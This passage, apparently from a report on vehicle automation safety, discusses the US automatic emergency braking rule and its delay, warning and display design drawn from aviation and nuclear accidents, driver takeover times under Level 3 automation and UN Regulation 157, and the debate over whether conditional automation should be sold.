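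The standard requires the brakes to activate at speeds above 100 km/h but does not specify how much they must slow the car. It also requires the systems to work in the dark, but testers run only the pedestrian no-contact tests in both daylight and darkness, and run those with other vehicles in daylight alone. The standard only partly addresses the circumstances of the two BlueCruise crashes, although the NTSB concluded that it addresses them. Both crashes happened at night and above 70 mph (113 km/h), where a system could comply while barely slowing the car.

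The standard tests for false braking in two situations that have confused radar and cameras: a steel plate in the road and a gap between two parked vehicles. The system may not add 0.25 g or more of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to what the driver applies in either situation. These tests can catch a crude fault, but they can't measure how often a rare one occurs. To show with 95% confidence that a system brakes falsely for fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless objects, a tester would need about 300,000 such objects with no false activations, and only records from cars in use can supply that many.

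Manufacturers are not allowed to give ordinary drivers a switch for turning off automatic braking, though they may let it deactivate in certain modes, such as towing. False braking therefore matters more, because an annoyed driver will no longer have an easy way to turn the system off.

NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million. Manufacturers objected. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that NHTSA made only small changes in November 2024, and that the president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". In January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reconsidered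 the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date for most manufacturers to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 model-year cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), called the delay unnecessary and found it confounding that the Transportation Department is also speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too.

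By NHTSA's figures, a two-year delay would lead to about 700 more deaths if no manufacturer met the standard early, although the agency expected many models to do so. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the harm from false braking if manufacturers had to meet the standard before their systems were ready. The test results are a good reason to give manufacturers more time for the tests at high speeds and in the dark, but a weak reason to postpone the daytime tests at lower speeds. NHTSA's 2023 proposal was staged in this way, with an extra year for some of the pedestrian tests in the dark, but the agency dropped the staging when it moved the whole standard to 2029.

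## Designing warnings and displays that tell the human what the machine is doing

A timely warning can still fail if the person doesn't understand it. It may need to convey that something is wrong, what the problem is, what to do, and who is in control now. A plain chime conveys only that something is wrong, and it may not convey even that in a car where similar chimes signal an open door or an unfastened seat belt.

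A chime is enough when the person can find out the rest by looking. A driver who looks up from a phone and sees a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead knows what is wrong and what to do. But if lane centring switches itself off on a straight road, the road looks the same, and the driver may not realize they have to steer until the car drifts. Signals about the machine's state therefore have to carry more information than signals about the road.

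### Sound, light, touch and speech

| Channel | Speed | Information it can carry | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard light or text | Slow unless the driver is already looking there | Symbols, colours, words | The driver is looking elsewhere, or looks at it instead of the road |
| Head-up display (an image in the driver's view of the road) | Fast for a driver looking ahead | The same, and it can mark the hazard itself | The driver is looking down, or sunlight washes it out |
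| Tone | Fast wherever the driver is looking | Urgency, sometimes direction | Noise masks it, it resembles other tones, or it startles |
| Speech | Slow, because the words take time | What is wrong and what to do | The emergency is over before the sentence is |
| Vibration in the seat or wheel | Fast wherever the driver is looking | Urgency, sometimes direction | A rough road masks it, or the driver isn't touching the part that vibrates |
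| Force on the wheel or pedal | Fast for a hand or foot already there | Which way to steer, and how hard | Nobody is holding the wheel, or the driver resists |

*Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Li and Huang, 2022) compared several of these channels. Thirty drivers in a simulator followed a car that suddenly braked hard, and the warning came when the time to collision fell below 3 seconds. Drivers took 632 milliseconds to brake without a warning, 568 with a dashboard warning, 510 with a tone, 472 with seat vibration, 457 with a head-up display and 448 with all four at once. A car at 72 km/h travels 2.4 metres in the 120 milliseconds between the slowest and fastest warnings. The dashboard warning also more than doubled the average glance away from the road, from 165 to 348 milliseconds.

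These drivers were ready to brake. They drove the same route seven times, and even without a warning they reacted in less than half the 1.5 seconds a surprised driver needs. The run without a warning always came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Drivers watching the car in front will also notice a head-up display that someone reading a phone would miss. *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System* summarizes an earlier experiment in which Scott and Gray found that touch warnings improved braking more than sound or light warnings did.

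Drivers did not respond significantly faster to the combined warning than to the head-up display or the vibration alone. The better reason for combining channels is that one may get through when another is blocked. *Effects of Temporal Characteristics on Pilots Perceiving Audiovisual Warning Signals* supports this, finding that sound alone was among the most effective signals when the pilots' task was easy, but simultaneous sound and light worked best when the task was demanding. Combined warnings can also be annoying. Ma's drivers considered the combined warning the most useful but gave it a low score for user experience, so designers should save it for emergencies.

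Laboratory tests can also overstate how well a warning channel works in real use. *Multimodal In-Vehicle Hypoglycemia Warning for Drivers With Type 1 Diabetes* tested a spoken warning with and without coloured lighting in the car. Drivers tended to prefer both together, but less so on a real road, probably because daylight made the lighting harder to see.

### Directional and graded warnings

*Evaluating longitudinal speed control dynamics approaching work zones* cites evidence that a warning sound from the same side as the hazard draws the driver's attention to it and shortens the time before braking. It also reports that spoken directions are more likely than a buzzer to produce the right evasive action.

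A vibration on the left of the seat, however, could mean either that the hazard is on the left or that the driver should steer left, and a driver who picks the wrong meaning steers into the hazard. The designer has to choose one meaning and check that untrained people pick the same one. Force on the steering wheel largely avoids this problem because it pushes the wheel in the direction the car should go.

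A graded warning starts mildly and becomes more urgent, like the sequence that train drivers get before automatic braking. Ma and colleagues tested a head-up warning with an early stage at 5 seconds to collision and an urgent one at 3 seconds. Drivers braked 490 milliseconds after the 5-second mark, compared with 733 milliseconds for drivers who got only the urgent stage. Timing explains nearly all of this difference, so a single warning at 5 seconds might have worked just as well. Drivers who got only the urgent stage braked 457 milliseconds after it appeared, which means it appeared about 276 milliseconds after the 5-second mark. Drivers who got the early stage had that much more time, and they braked 243 milliseconds sooner.

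Drivers also trusted the two-stage warning less. Ma and colleagues suggest that an early stage produces more warnings that turn out to be unnecessary. Warning in stages is still useful when the early evidence is weak, provided the first stage is mild, such as a small symbol in the driver's view of the road.

Reaction time is also an incomplete measure of how well any warning works. *ELI*, a study of a conversational driving assistant, notes that a driver may respond quickly without understanding the traffic or the reason for the signal.

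### Showing the result, not the command

Early on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam and water, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light in the control room led the operators to think it had shut.

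The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. This time the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, and about half of the reactor core eventually melted.

The temperature of the drain pipe below the valve was better evidence than the light. It reached 285°F (141°C), and one of the plant's emergency procedures treated 200°F (93°C) as a sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F for some time, so the operators were used to high readings. Because the light also suggested that the valve was closed, they put the 285°F reading down to leftover heat.

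An indicator should show the result of a command, measured by a sensor on the thing that is supposed to change. For a valve, that means a switch that detects its position or, better, a meter that detects flow through the pipe. An indicator that only repeats the command looks like feedback but doesn't show what the machine did. If only the command is available, the label should read "close signal sent" instead of "closed". The system should also raise an alarm if the result still doesn't match the command after the action should have finished.

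A driver is less likely to make this mistake because they can feel whether the car is braking. Someone who operates a mining truck from an office can't feel this, so their screen has to show the truck's measured speed as well as the braking command.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when the human believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another. *Adaptive automation* defines it for driving as believing that the automation is on when it's off, or the reverse. More kinds of mode confusion are possible in aircraft, because an autopilot or autothrottle can be on in any of several modes that control different things.

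*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes how an unnoticed change in autothrottle mode contributed to the crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode that instead began a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then changed to HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controls airspeed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft lost speed, and an attempt to climb away at 100 feet (30 metres) came too late. The tail struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

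A Boeing 777 displays the autothrottle's mode as a word at the top of each pilot's main screen. The Asiana crew could have read it, whereas the Lion Air crew of the 737 MAX faced software that their manual left out. But a small word that changes silently is easy to miss during a difficult approach. Sheridan accepts that pilots need better training in how the modes work, but he also asks whether a system can have too many modes for a busy crew to track.

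*Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* records a milder case in a Tesla Model X. When the experimenter asked the driver to turn Autopilot back on, the driver said they thought it was already on, then recalled that they had probably turned it off earlier.

Researchers have found that such confusion is common:

- For IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. A steering-wheel icon turned from green to grey when lane centring became inactive. Most of those without training struggled to identify when this had happened. Many of those who had received a short briefing got it right but often couldn't explain why the system had stopped.
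- In a survey of 1,260 owners of partially automated cars, most Tesla and General Motors owners believed that lane centring stayed on while they steered within the lane. In their cars it did not.
- Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, had 40 people drive a simulated Level 2 car in several sessions over three weeks. In sharp bends the lane centring stopped but the cruise control kept running. At the end, the drivers scored only 5 to 6 out of 10 when asked whether the cruise control stopped too, and a driver who marked the middle of the scale would have scored 5.

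Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the evidence on Level 2 systems for the UK Department for Transport, also found that drivers had a limited understanding of what the systems could do and of their own responsibilities.

The IIHS volunteers did better at recognizing what the system was doing than what it wasn't. Almost all of them could tell when the cruise control had detected a vehicle or adjusted the speed. Most of them, trained or not, struggled to recognize that it hadn't detected a vehicle ahead that was still beyond its range, which is when the driver has to be ready to brake.

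A louder signal for every change of mode would help, but IIHS notes that drivers often find audible alerts annoying. A reasonable compromise is to use a sound or vibration when the machine stops steering, because the driver has to take over, and only an icon when the driver presses a button to start it steering. Having fewer modes would help more than either signal. If lane centring and cruise control always stopped together, drivers would have less to remember, though they would lose a function that was still working.

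### Showing what the machine has detected

When an alarm is silent, the road may be clear or the sensors may have missed something. Continuous feedback can help the driver tell which by showing what the machine has detected, its confidence level and its planned action.

*From awareness to intent* (2026) tested this with 48 people in a simulator whose automation could fail without any alert. A head-up display showed either what the system had detected or the manoeuvre it planned. Both kinds of information improved takeovers, apparently by making drivers more aware of the situation. Showing the detections increased awareness more, while showing the planned manoeuvre increased trust more. In a silent failure, a display that outlines every vehicle except the stopped one ahead gives a driver who is looking a reason to brake, even though no alarm has sounded.

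Continuous feedback may also stop drivers from taking over needlessly. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that sharing the car's picture of complex city traffic made drivers switch off the automation less often, without slowing their response when they had to take over. This is an improvement only if the automation could have handled the situations in which drivers would otherwise have switched it off.

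The evidence on showing the machine's confidence is harder to interpret. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts two earlier experiments. In one, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased both awareness and trust. In the other, by Helldin and colleagues, abstract bars led drivers to take control sooner but trust the automation less. Lower trust is appropriate if the automation is less reliable than drivers had assumed. A confidence display should help people rely on the machine when it is right and take over when it is wrong. In *Sometimes right sometimes wrong*, an experiment with 20 people, drivers made more correct takeover decisions when the displayed confidence matched the system's actual reliability.

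That match is hard to achieve in the cases that matter most. In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's combined sensors did not register the stopped car until just before impact, so until then a display could have shown only an empty road. It would have helped only a driver who compared it with the view through the windscreen.

Experiments support the usual objection to such displays, that they draw the driver's eyes from the road. In a simulator study by Monsaingeon and colleagues, half of the drivers had sounds, steering-wheel feedback and an indicator on the instrument panel that showed how close the automation was to its limits. Before sharp bends, these drivers spent about five times as large a share of their looking time on the instrument panel as the others did. They also rated their workload higher, at 21.6 out of 60 compared with 16.2. They knew more about the automation's limits in bends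 and traffic jams, but after it stopped, they steered better only in fog, where they stayed about 0.3 metres from the middle of the lane compared with 0.43 metres for the others. The researchers found no significant benefit for driving in bends, in traffic jams or on roads without markings.

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) found that an extra display by itself made monitoring worse. Interrupting the driver's entertainment worked better because people then began switching their attention between the screen and the road. The display helped only alongside these interruptions. A display can therefore inform drivers who are already monitoring, but it seems a poor way to get them to start.

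Designers can reduce the attention a display demands by putting the information in the driver's view of the road and showing little of it. The *Multi-Session* paper reports that drawing the car's own planned path increased trust, while adding the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. Drivers can feel vibrations without looking at a display, and *Buzz Buzz* (2026) explores using them to convey road conditions to drivers who are doing something else. Similarly, Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that military dashboards that explain an AI system's conclusions can make the system easier to understand, but the added complexity can weaken the operator's control.

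### Alarm floods and the Air France 447 stall warning

At Three Mile Island, about 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, an operator, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and a common threshold is ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Each alarm may be sensible on its own, but a single fault can push dozens of measurements out of range at once. Software can group alarms that share a cause, put the cause first and move the expected consequences to a secondary list. It shouldn't delete them, because one may come from a second, unrelated fault.

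In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the flight computers detected that the speed measurements were inconsistent. But the crew's screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and no message identified the airspeed as the problem. The messages also replaced one another rapidly, and reading them took attention away from the flight path.

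The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled: its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The stall warning, a recorded voice calling "stall" followed by a chirping sound, continued for 54 seconds. It then stopped, although the stall had become worse.

The warning depended on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow. These need enough airflow to work, so the software ignored them when all measured speeds were below 60 knots (111 km/h), to avoid false alarms. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet (3,000 metres) per minute with its nose still up, and the measured speeds had dropped below that limit. When the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the speeds rose, the software accepted the angle readings again and the warning returned. At least twice, he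 reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

This reversal didn't cause the stall. The captain returned to the cockpit just before the warning stopped, and the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by then. The 54 seconds in which the pilots didn't respond to a correct warning probably mattered more. The BEA found that other crews had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false when their speed readings failed. Pilots rarely met the warning in training, and on this flight no clear visual signal accompanied it. The cockpit didn't display the angle of the airflow either. The flight director, a pair of bars that show which way to steer, kept disappearing and reappearing and may have directed the pilot to raise the nose.

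The software treated missing data as if there were no danger. It could have continued the warning until valid readings showed the stall was over, or announced that the stall warning was unavailable. Testers can find this kind of fault by simulating right and wrong responses from every state the machine can reach, including states its designers consider impossible.

### A checklist for warnings

1. Can people who have never used the machine say what is wrong, what to do and who is in control after a single signal?
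2. Does the signal reach someone who is looking down, has both hands off the wheel or is sitting in a noisy cab?
3. Does each indicator show a measured result? If it shows only a command, does its label make that clear?
4. When the machine hands work to the human, can the human notice without looking at the dashboard?
5. Does a failed sensor look different from a safe situation?
6. Does the warning continue until the danger has passed, and never restart because of the right response?
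7. When one fault triggers many alarms, does the cause appear first?
8. Do people who aren't expecting an emergency respond better with the display than without it, even counting the time they spend looking at it?

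## Handing control back to the human in time

A driver who gets a takeover request has to resume the whole job of driving, perhaps after half an hour of watching a film, whereas one who gets a collision warning only has to brake or swerve. Conditional automation (Level 3), which allows the driver to look away, depends on this handover. The designer has to decide how much time to allow for it and what the car does if the driver doesn't respond.

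### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) while its driver reads a book. Roadworks 200 metres ahead have removed the lane markings that the software needs. The car will get there in 10 seconds, so if it asks for help now, the time budget is 10 seconds. A full takeover then goes like this:

1. The car recognizes the limit. The later this happens, the less time is left for everything else.
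2. It issues the takeover request, ideally through more than one channel.
3. The driver looks up at the road.
4. The driver drops the book, grips the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals, often while still looking up.
5. The driver works out what is going on: the markings stop, the left lane closes and there is a van alongside.
6. The driver makes a first deliberate input by steering or braking.
7. The driver settles into steady control of speed and lane position.

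"Takeover time" normally means the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, but researchers measure it in different ways. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) traces the disagreement to an international standard, ISO 21959, which ends the interval at "the start of manual driving". Some experimenters end it when the driver's hands reach the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others wait until the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel.

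Liang and colleagues prefer the later endpoint. They cite experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready barely varied between traffic situations, probably because people grab the wheel almost by reflex. That time is therefore a poor guide to whether the driver has understood the road. The later endpoint is also imperfect, since a startled driver can brake hard before working out what is happening.

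### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. They accepted braking, steering or a button press as the end of the takeover time. The study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The longest mean doesn't come from unusually slow people. In that experiment the car gave a 60-second countdown, and the drivers used about a third of it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, found a similar pattern when they reviewed 25 earlier experiments. These were the four most common time budgets:

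| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 s | 2.1 s | 1.9 s |
| 6 s | 2.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 7 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |

Drivers given 7 seconds instead of 3 responded more slowly, which used up nearly half of the extra time. The rows come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that giving drivers another second adds only about half a second of margin.

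Eriksson and Stanton measured takeovers with no hazard, such as those before a planned motorway exit. Their 26 drivers travelled at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h) and either read a newspaper or monitored the car. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Reading made their takeover times longer and more variable. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) urges designers to consider this range as well as the average.

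A driver who takes 25 seconds to take over on an empty road might take 3 if a lorry were blocking it, so takeover times measured without urgency reflect willingness as much as ability. Zhang and colleagues want future experiments to separate the two. In their analysis, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they could hear or feel the request. They were also faster if they had done a takeover earlier in the same experiment. That last effect is a reason to distrust the averages, because a volunteer may face several takeovers in an hour while a car owner may go weeks without one.

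Traffic also affects takeover time. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds on a nearly empty road and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found that manoeuvres were longer and more variable when the hazard was pedestrians rather than crashed vehicles. The type of hazard affected driving more than a conversation or a memory task did. This doesn't conflict with the finding about visual tasks, because talking and remembering occupy the mind more than the eyes.

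Takeover times recorded on real roads are much shorter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in self-driving cars under test. But those cars had test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the records are weak evidence of how quickly a customer reading a book would take over.

### Steering after the takeover

A driver can take over quickly but badly. The meta-analysis covered takeover time but not takeover quality, as Martens and Zhang point out in a 2020 presentation of it, *Transition from automated to manual driving*.

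In 2014 Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds used a simulator to study how drivers resume control from automation. The automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers who could predict the switch steered more steadily after about the first 10 seconds. In both conditions, though, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their position in the lane, long enough for a car travelling at 20 metres per second to cover roughly 700 to 800 metres.

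Part of the problem may be physical. In 2016 Holly Russell and colleagues at Stanford had 22 drivers practise a lane change on a test track, with the car driving itself between attempts. When the experimenters changed how sharply the steering responded, drivers needed time to adjust, even though they knew about the change. A driver who last steered at 50 km/h in town and takes over at 120 km/h on a motorway faces a similar change, because the same turn of the wheel moves the car sideways much faster.

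Unsteady steering is mostly harmless on a straight, empty road but more dangerous in a narrow lane beside a concrete barrier, as is often found at roadworks. The car should therefore request a takeover well before the roadworks, so that the driver has regained steady control by the time the lane narrows.

### Why the average misleads

Takeover times are right-skewed: most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take far longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a reasonable model. Suppose the median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. The time within which a given share of drivers responds is then

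time = 2.5 × e^(0.5*z*)

where *z* is the matching point on the standard bell curve. For 95% of drivers *z* is 1.645, which gives 5.7 seconds. For 99% it is 2.326, which gives 8.0 seconds. The mean is only 2.8 seconds, and 40% of drivers take longer than that.

The assumed spread is realistic. This model's mean is 1.13 times its median, and Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.12 in the 14 studies that reported both figures.

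Drivers also need time to do something after their first input. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that tested margins of 3 to 6 seconds between the takeover and the limit. A margin of 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the rate the experimenters had set. Combining that margin with the model gives this table:

| Time budget | Drivers who have done nothing when the car reaches the limit | Drivers with less than 4 s left after their first input, or none |
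|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8% | 97% |
| 7 s | 2% | 36% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 4% |
| 15 s | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Experimenters have often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take back control. By this estimate, nearly all drivers can touch the controls in that time, but a third need longer to use the controls well.

The table probably underestimates how many drivers miss the longer budgets, because drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. If the median response time rises to 5 seconds, 8% of drivers miss a 10-second budget instead of 0.3%. The model also leaves out drivers who are asleep or unconscious, for whom no budget is long enough.

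### Budgets that adapt to the driver

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time people need to take back control. Recommendations from the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experimenters judged success differently. One team wanted takeovers to be both safe and quick, and accepted 10 seconds. Another asked older people what they liked, and they preferred 45 seconds to 15. Speed also matters. A third team found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

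The review proposes an inverted-U relationship between the time budget and the quality of the outcome. If the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, the driver overreacts or crashes. Outcomes improve as the budget grows, peak, and then slowly decline. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, and the wait is inefficient and irritating.

Liang and colleagues drew this curve from the literature as a hypothesis, and they call for experiments to measure it. Giving drivers too little time causes crashes, while the studies they cite on too much time mainly show that safety stops improving and comfort and efficiency get worse. A designer who is unsure should therefore allow more time, unless the request comes so early that drivers start ignoring it.

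Instead of one fixed budget, they recommend calculating one for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic, the automation's own data, and sensors on the steering wheel and pedals. Cameras that track the driver's gaze could also help, although Liang and colleagues consider the evidence for them less mature. In the experiments they tabulate, the recommended time budgets amounted to an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a 6-second buffer.

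In the lognormal example, allowing for the slowest 1% of drivers rather than the median driver uses up 5.5 seconds of that buffer, which leaves half a second for the manoeuvre. To reduce this spread, a prediction has to identify in advance which drivers are likely to be slow, not just get the average right.

Adaptive time budgets also depend on early knowledge of where the automation will reach its limit. A map can show a motorway exit several kilometres ahead, so the car can wait for a good moment to hand over control and still give the driver 30 seconds. A map can't show a load that has just fallen off a lorry, but the car can still gain time by slowing down. Covering 300 metres takes 9 seconds at 120 km/h and 13.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

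### What Regulation 157 requires

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The regulation covers systems that drive a car in its lane for long periods on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h.

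If the driver never responds, a car at 130 km/h that brakes as early and as hard as the regulation normally allows would do the following:

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and cuts off films and other entertainment on its built-in displays | 0 m |
| By 4 s | Escalates the request and adds a vibration or similar warning | 144 m |
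| 10 s | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre: switches on the hazard lights and slows by up to 4 metres per second every second | 361 m |
| 19 s | Comes to a standstill, switches the automation off and leaves the hazard lights on | 524 m |

For a planned event such as an exit, the car must request a handover early enough for this sequence to finish before the car reaches the event. That means at least 524 metres ahead at 130 km/h, or about 200 metres at 60 km/h. For an unplanned event, the car must request a handover as soon as it detects the problem.

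The 10 seconds differ from the time budgets in most experiments, where the simulator typically puts crashed vehicles in the lane and the driver has to avoid them. Under Regulation 157, the system has to keep driving during the request, stop for a stationary vehicle in its lane, and brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. A driver who responds after 12 seconds may find the car already slowing with its hazard lights on, and can still take over. As long as the system still works, the regulation protects slow responders much better than the table of time budgets suggests.

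The protection is weaker after a severe failure of the automation or the car. The manoeuvre may then begin immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system no longer meets its other requirements. The driver may be needed at once, with no guaranteed warning time.

A hand on the wheel is poor evidence that the driver has taken over. If the driver responds to a request by gripping the wheel but doesn't steer or use the pedals, the regulation allows the automation to switch off only once the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive. The car may not then drop into a lower level of continuous automation, which removes one opportunity for mode confusion. But a steering aid may remain and fade out while the driver gets used to steering again. Merat's results suggest that manufacturers should use this option.

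### Stopping in a live lane

A minimal risk manoeuvre ends in a standstill, so its safety depends on where the car stops. Regulation 157 calls for stopping where the risk is as low as possible in the circumstances. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder, but the car may stop in its own lane if it can't change lanes safely. A system limited to 60 km/h doesn't have to be able to change lanes.

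This is acceptable in a traffic jam, because the vehicles behind are slow and their drivers expect to stop. Drivers on a fast motorway at night don't expect to stop. A lorry at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels 44 metres while its driver reacts, then needs about 84 metres more to stop if it slows by 5 metres per second every second.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025, each involving a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with driver assistance engaged, show how dangerous a stationary car can be. The driver assistance was partial automation (Level 2), so Regulation 157 did not govern it.

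At about 9:25 pm on 6 October, one of the cars was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry driver tried to avoid it but clipped the back, pushing it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that the Florida Highway Patrol didn't know why the car had stopped. Just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup truck hit the other car from behind on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and killed its driver. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports clear weather and normal road conditions.

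The news site Electrek linked two fatal Tesla crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA by matching details like the place, time and model. Both reports give the car's speed as 0 mph and list the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Popa (2026) notes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla blacked out the description of each crash, the software version, and whether the road was one the system was meant for. The public therefore can't tell whether the drivers were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

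It is also unknown why the cars stopped. Electrek suggests that the software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or that the Florida driver had a medical emergency while the system held the car. The cars may also have stopped by design. Tesla's manuals say that Autosteer, its lane-centring function, turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a halt if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings. The filings don't establish that the software stopped either car, because manufacturers must report any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

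Whatever their cause, the crashes are evidence against any safety case that assumes a car is out of danger once it stops. Stopping in the lane may still be the best choice for a car whose sensors can no longer detect the road. But if the sensors work, the driver is unresponsive and there is a hard shoulder to the right, the car should keep moving slowly until it can pull over and stop, then call for help.

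It is hard to say how often Level 3 cars would end up in this position. Suppose 100,000 of them each drive themselves for 100 hours a year and issue a takeover request once an hour. In the lognormal example, 1 driver in 360 takes longer than 10 seconds, so the fleet would begin about 28,000 minimal risk manoeuvres a year. Most of these drivers would take over before the car stopped. If every manoeuvre began at 130 km/h, only about 250 a year would end in a standstill. The real number would surely be higher, because some drivers fall asleep or are ill.

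### Whether to sell conditional automation at all

Critics of Level 3 object that it encourages people to stop paying attention but still depends on them to take over. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2017 that the company had dropped its own motorway driving system after filming employees who napped, put on make-up and used their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). Volvo and Ford also said around that time that they intended to skip Level 3.

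The Google employees, however, had been told to watch the road. Their behaviour is therefore evidence against Level 2 at least as much as against Level 3, and supporters of conditional automation tend to see it that way. If people can't keep watching for rare failures, a car that doesn't require them to is safer. A Level 2 driver may get no warning before the car makes a mistake, whereas a Level 3 driver gets a request to take over and, in Regulation 157's normal case, at least 10 seconds during which the car keeps driving.

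Critics can argue that a car able to handle every emergency and then park itself is really a Level 4 car, and that the manufacturer should wait until it has built one. They also worry about blame. Liang and colleagues describe how a manufacturer could accuse a driver of ignoring a request to take over, while the driver could answer that being given a long time to respond had encouraged complacency. Mercedes-Benz tried to settle this in advance by accepting responsibility for crashes that its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, caused while driving.

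Buyers have shown little interest in Level 3 cars so far. Honda leased only 100 in Japan in 2021. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for use in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. In January 2026 it left the system out of its revised S-Class because of low demand and high cost. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for use on set roads at up to 80 km/h. General Motors has announced a system for 2028, as has Ford after changing its mind. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains how such cars gain approval.

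Supervised systems have meanwhile progressed. Popa reports that the Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 under a separate UN regulation for driver assistance, but kept its reasoning secret as commercially sensitive. Popa adds that an EU-wide vote was due in October. There are too few Level 3 cars on the road for crash statistics to show which approach is safer.

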